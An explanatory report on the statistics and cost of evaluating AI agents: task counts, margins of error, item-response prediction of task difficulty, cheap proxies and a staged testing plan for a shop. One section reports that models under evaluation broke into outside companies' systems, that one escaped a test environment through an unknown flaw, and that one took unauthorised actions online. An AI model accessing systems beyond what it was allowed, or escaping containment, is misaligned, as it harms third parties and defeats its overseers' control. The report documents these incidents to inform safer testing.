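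Adding new tasks improves an estimate of average success more than repeating the same tasks does. Suppose that half of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks and half from luck on each attempt. Running each of 26 tasks five times instead of once would reduce the margin of error from 18 points to 14, but using the same 130 runs on 130 different tasks would reduce it to 8. Repeated attempts are still necessary for measuring consistency.

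Comparing two agents takes fewer tasks when both attempt the same ones, because tasks that both pass or both fail do not affect the difference. If two similar agents get different results on 10% of 500 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. It would be nearly 6 if each agent had its own random set of tasks.

A buyer needs to run more tasks when the agents being compared are close in performance. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results as if testers had stopped early. A partial test counted as sufficient if it rarely contradicted the full result, covered all the main groups of tasks, and left at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. Determining which agent scored higher took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld (a test of agents that use apps), 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench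 Lite, even 95% was not enough, because too many comparisons stayed undecided. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks to determine whether one agent led by at least 5 or 10 points. A company that would switch models only for a larger improvement therefore should not pay for the extra tasks needed to detect a one-point difference.

### Making agent tests cheaper

Developers can shrink static benchmarks much more than agentic ones. According to Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing for one large collection of static tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agentic benchmarks, the best reduction was a factor of 2 to 3.5, from Ndzomga's method of keeping only tasks of medium difficulty. Each remaining task still requires a long run and gives a noisy result.

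Stopping runs early, with the kind of outcome predictor Cao examined, reduces the cost of each task. On SWE-bench Verified, Shi and colleagues' predictor stopped about 35% of runs early and was correct about 95% of the time. This saved about 30% of the tokens, which would be roughly $200 on a $715 pass. It changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average and left the ranking almost unchanged. But Cao found that averages can hide large errors for particular agents.

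Another approach is to predict results on individual tasks without running them. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates. They give each model an ability $\theta_m$, each scaffold an ability $\theta_s$ and each task a difficulty $\beta_j$, and predict that the agent succeeds with probability

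$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j)}}.$$

If the model's ability is 1, the scaffold's is 0.5 and the task's difficulty is 0.5, the predicted chance of success is 73%. If the difficulty is instead 2.5, the chance falls to 27%.

Ge and colleagues predicted a new task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a correct solution. On new SWE-bench Verified tasks, their predictions separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a forecast that used only each agent's average success rate. For new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold, the AUROC was 0.93, although each task's average success rate alone gave 0.85. Predictions for a new benchmark were weaker, with an AUROC of at most 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on a benchmark that tests whether agents can make programs faster.

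Evaluators can also use the method to choose which tasks to run. A task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing reveals about five times as much about its ability as one it has a 95% chance of completing. For new combinations of familiar parts, the method's estimate before any runs was as accurate as one from running about ten random tasks, though this advantage had disappeared after about 40 tasks. Ten tasks cost $12 on SWE-bench Verified at Sonnet 4.5's prices but about $4,000 on the long tasks with Astra, so this kind of saving could matter most where tasks are longest.

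Adding the two abilities assumes that a better scaffold helps every model equally, which was not true on CORE-Bench. Ge and colleagues warn that their assumption may fail as developers train more models to work with particular scaffolds.

### Costs other than computing

Deployment-like evaluation requires building and maintaining an environment. Before Kapoor and colleagues created shared software for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. They also paid for runs with one scaffold, then had to discard the results because test data had leaked into the scaffold. Slow environments also lengthen testing. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that interaction with the environment takes up 34% of testing time on WebArena, which simulates websites, and 41% on τ²-bench.

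Staff time can matter more than computer time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By its February progress report, METR (2026) considered the enlarged set nearly saturated. It now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Building replacements is slow, partly because METR pays experts to do most of the tasks so that it knows how long they take.

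Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks near the limit of their ability for about 3% of what the human work would cost. By that estimate, one expert attempt costs as much as about 33 agent attempts, but testers can reuse the expert's result for every later model. When an experiment needs people to talk to the model, testers have to pay participants again for each new model. Paying them less can also distort the results, as METR suspected in its second trial with programmers.

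Replaying real conversations is cheaper than recruiting people, but it raises privacy concerns. Leaving out users who withhold their data also makes the sample less representative. A company with little traffic may have too few conversations to find rare failures, and outside researchers usually have none. Hugging Face argues that high prices also keep academics, journalists and government institutes from running evaluations, leaving AI companies to check their own products. It recommends publishing full records of test runs so that others can reuse them. But these records can also help developers train for the test.

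Finally, realistic conditions change, which makes results hard to compare over time. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name without notice, and that an update to OpenAI's software interface broke several scaffolds. If an agent's score rises between March and June, the cause may be a change in the agent, the websites it uses or the simulated customers. Rerunning the old agent alongside the new one solves this problem but doubles the cost of the test.

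### Tests that reached real systems

An agent with real tools can do damage during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were instructed to solve security challenges and told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

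Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, although the rate among runs that actually had internet access could be much higher. Two of the three organisations had not noticed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the review missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more.

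Meta disclosed a similar breach in August. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that the outside testing company Irregular had accidentally given Meta's model internet access, and that Irregular said this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several AI companies. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had also broken into three companies' systems.

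Some incidents had causes other than configuration errors. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

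The Claude models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products, as is standard when measuring what a model can do. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Telling a model that it is in a simulation therefore does not make a test safe, and may make it more dangerous if the statement is false. A static test without tools carries no such risk, but testers who give a model tools need to check the isolation themselves before a run and monitor it throughout. A person familiar with the Meta incident told Gold that as models improve, tests have to become more complex, which leaves more room for mistakes.

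### A staged plan for one shop

A buyer can keep these costs down by using cheap tests to reject most candidates and expensive ones to choose among the rest. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle returns and has 20 models to choose from. An illustrative price of $0.50 per simulated customer is plausible, since Hugging Face lists costs between $0.31 and $180 for one pass over τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

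| Stage | Amount of testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 20 models, 100 static questions each, at $0.01 | $20 |
| Sandbox | 5 models, 100 tasks each, 12 passes, at $0.50 | $3,000 |
| Replay | 2 models, 20,000 replies each, at $0.06 including grading | $2,400 |
| Limited release | 1 model, 3,000 customers: $1,000 for staff to review conversations and $600 for mistakes | $1,600 |

The total is $7,020, not counting engineers' time, which could easily cost more. Running all 20 models through the sandbox and the replay would cost $36,000.

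Screening can reject models that are clearly too weak, such as those that misread the returns policy or cannot write a valid tool call, but it cannot identify the best model. If scores on the questions have a correlation of about 0.8 with agent scores, similar to the average in *PACE*, the best agent among the 20 models has a nearly 90% chance of scoring in the top five on the questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is only about 60%, so the shop should keep more candidates if it has no evidence that its questions predict how well models do the work.

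The sandbox is a copy of the shop with invented customers and no connection to real payments. The shop can use it to reject agents that often fail, ignore the policy, or succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. With 100 tasks, the margin of error at 70% success is 9 points, so the shop should choose its two finalists by how serious their mistakes are as well as by their scores.

The replay tests the finalists on the shop's actual mix of requests. If a behaviour occurs at rate $r$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent replies is $(1-r)^n$, which falls below 5% once $r$ exceeds about $3/n$. If graders reliably recognise a type of mistake and find no cases in 20,000 replies, the shop can be fairly confident that it occurs in fewer than about one reply in 6,700. But a replay cannot show how customers would react to the new replies, or whether a refund would go through.

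The shop can answer those questions with a limited release. It randomly sends 3,000 customers to the new agent and 3,000 to its existing service, and staff approve any refund above $50. If about 70% of requests succeed, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 2 percentage points. But even if none of the new agent's 3,000 customers experiences a particular serious failure, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. The shop should therefore keep requiring approval for refunds above $50 until it has seen many more cases.

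Nubank took a similar approach with its customer-service agent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandbox to real use. Setting these minimums in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result from a favourite model.

Whether the plan is worth $7,020 depends on how much a better model would save the shop. Suppose each failed request costs $10 in staff time. If the shop handles 100,000 requests a year, a model that succeeds 2 percentage points more often saves $20,000 a year. Testing then pays for itself within a year, on average, if it has more than a 35% chance of switching the shop from a worse model to this one. With 5,000 requests, the same improvement saves only $1,000. A shop of that size would do better to run a small sandbox test and have staff approve the agent's actions.

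### When a cheap proxy is enough

A static proxy is often enough when the candidates differ widely, when a wrong choice is easy to reverse, or when a person checks the work. *PACE* suggests using its questions to compare versions of a model during training and to decide which ones need a full agent test. A developer may make hundreds of these comparisons, and one mistake does little harm. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if nobody reviews its actions.

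The low price of running a proxy doesn't include the cost of creating it. To find its 100 questions, *PACE* needed each model's answers to more than 44,000 questions, which would cost roughly $800 to $900 per model at Sonnet 4.5's prices. It also needed agent scores, which were already public for the four benchmarks it studied. A company whose agent does an unusual job would have to pay to produce those scores too, so the proxy saves money only if the company uses it many times.

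Proxies are most likely to fail on new kinds of model. *PACE* warns that its errors may grow when a model's architecture or training method differs from those of the models used to choose the questions. Ge and colleagues' method cannot make predictions for a model or scaffold it has never seen. Limits on computing cause a related problem. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a limit that was high enough for last year's models may hide much of what a new one can do.

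A small agent test can show whether a proxy still works. Suppose the proxy predicts that a new model will complete 70% of SWE-bench Verified, but the model completes only 12 of 30 randomly chosen tasks. If the prediction were right, a result this low would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. Running the 30 tasks costs about $36 at Sonnet 4.5's prices, and such a result would justify paying for the full test. A result close to 70% would be less informative because 30 tasks give a margin of error of 16 points, so the test could miss a moderate error in the proxy.
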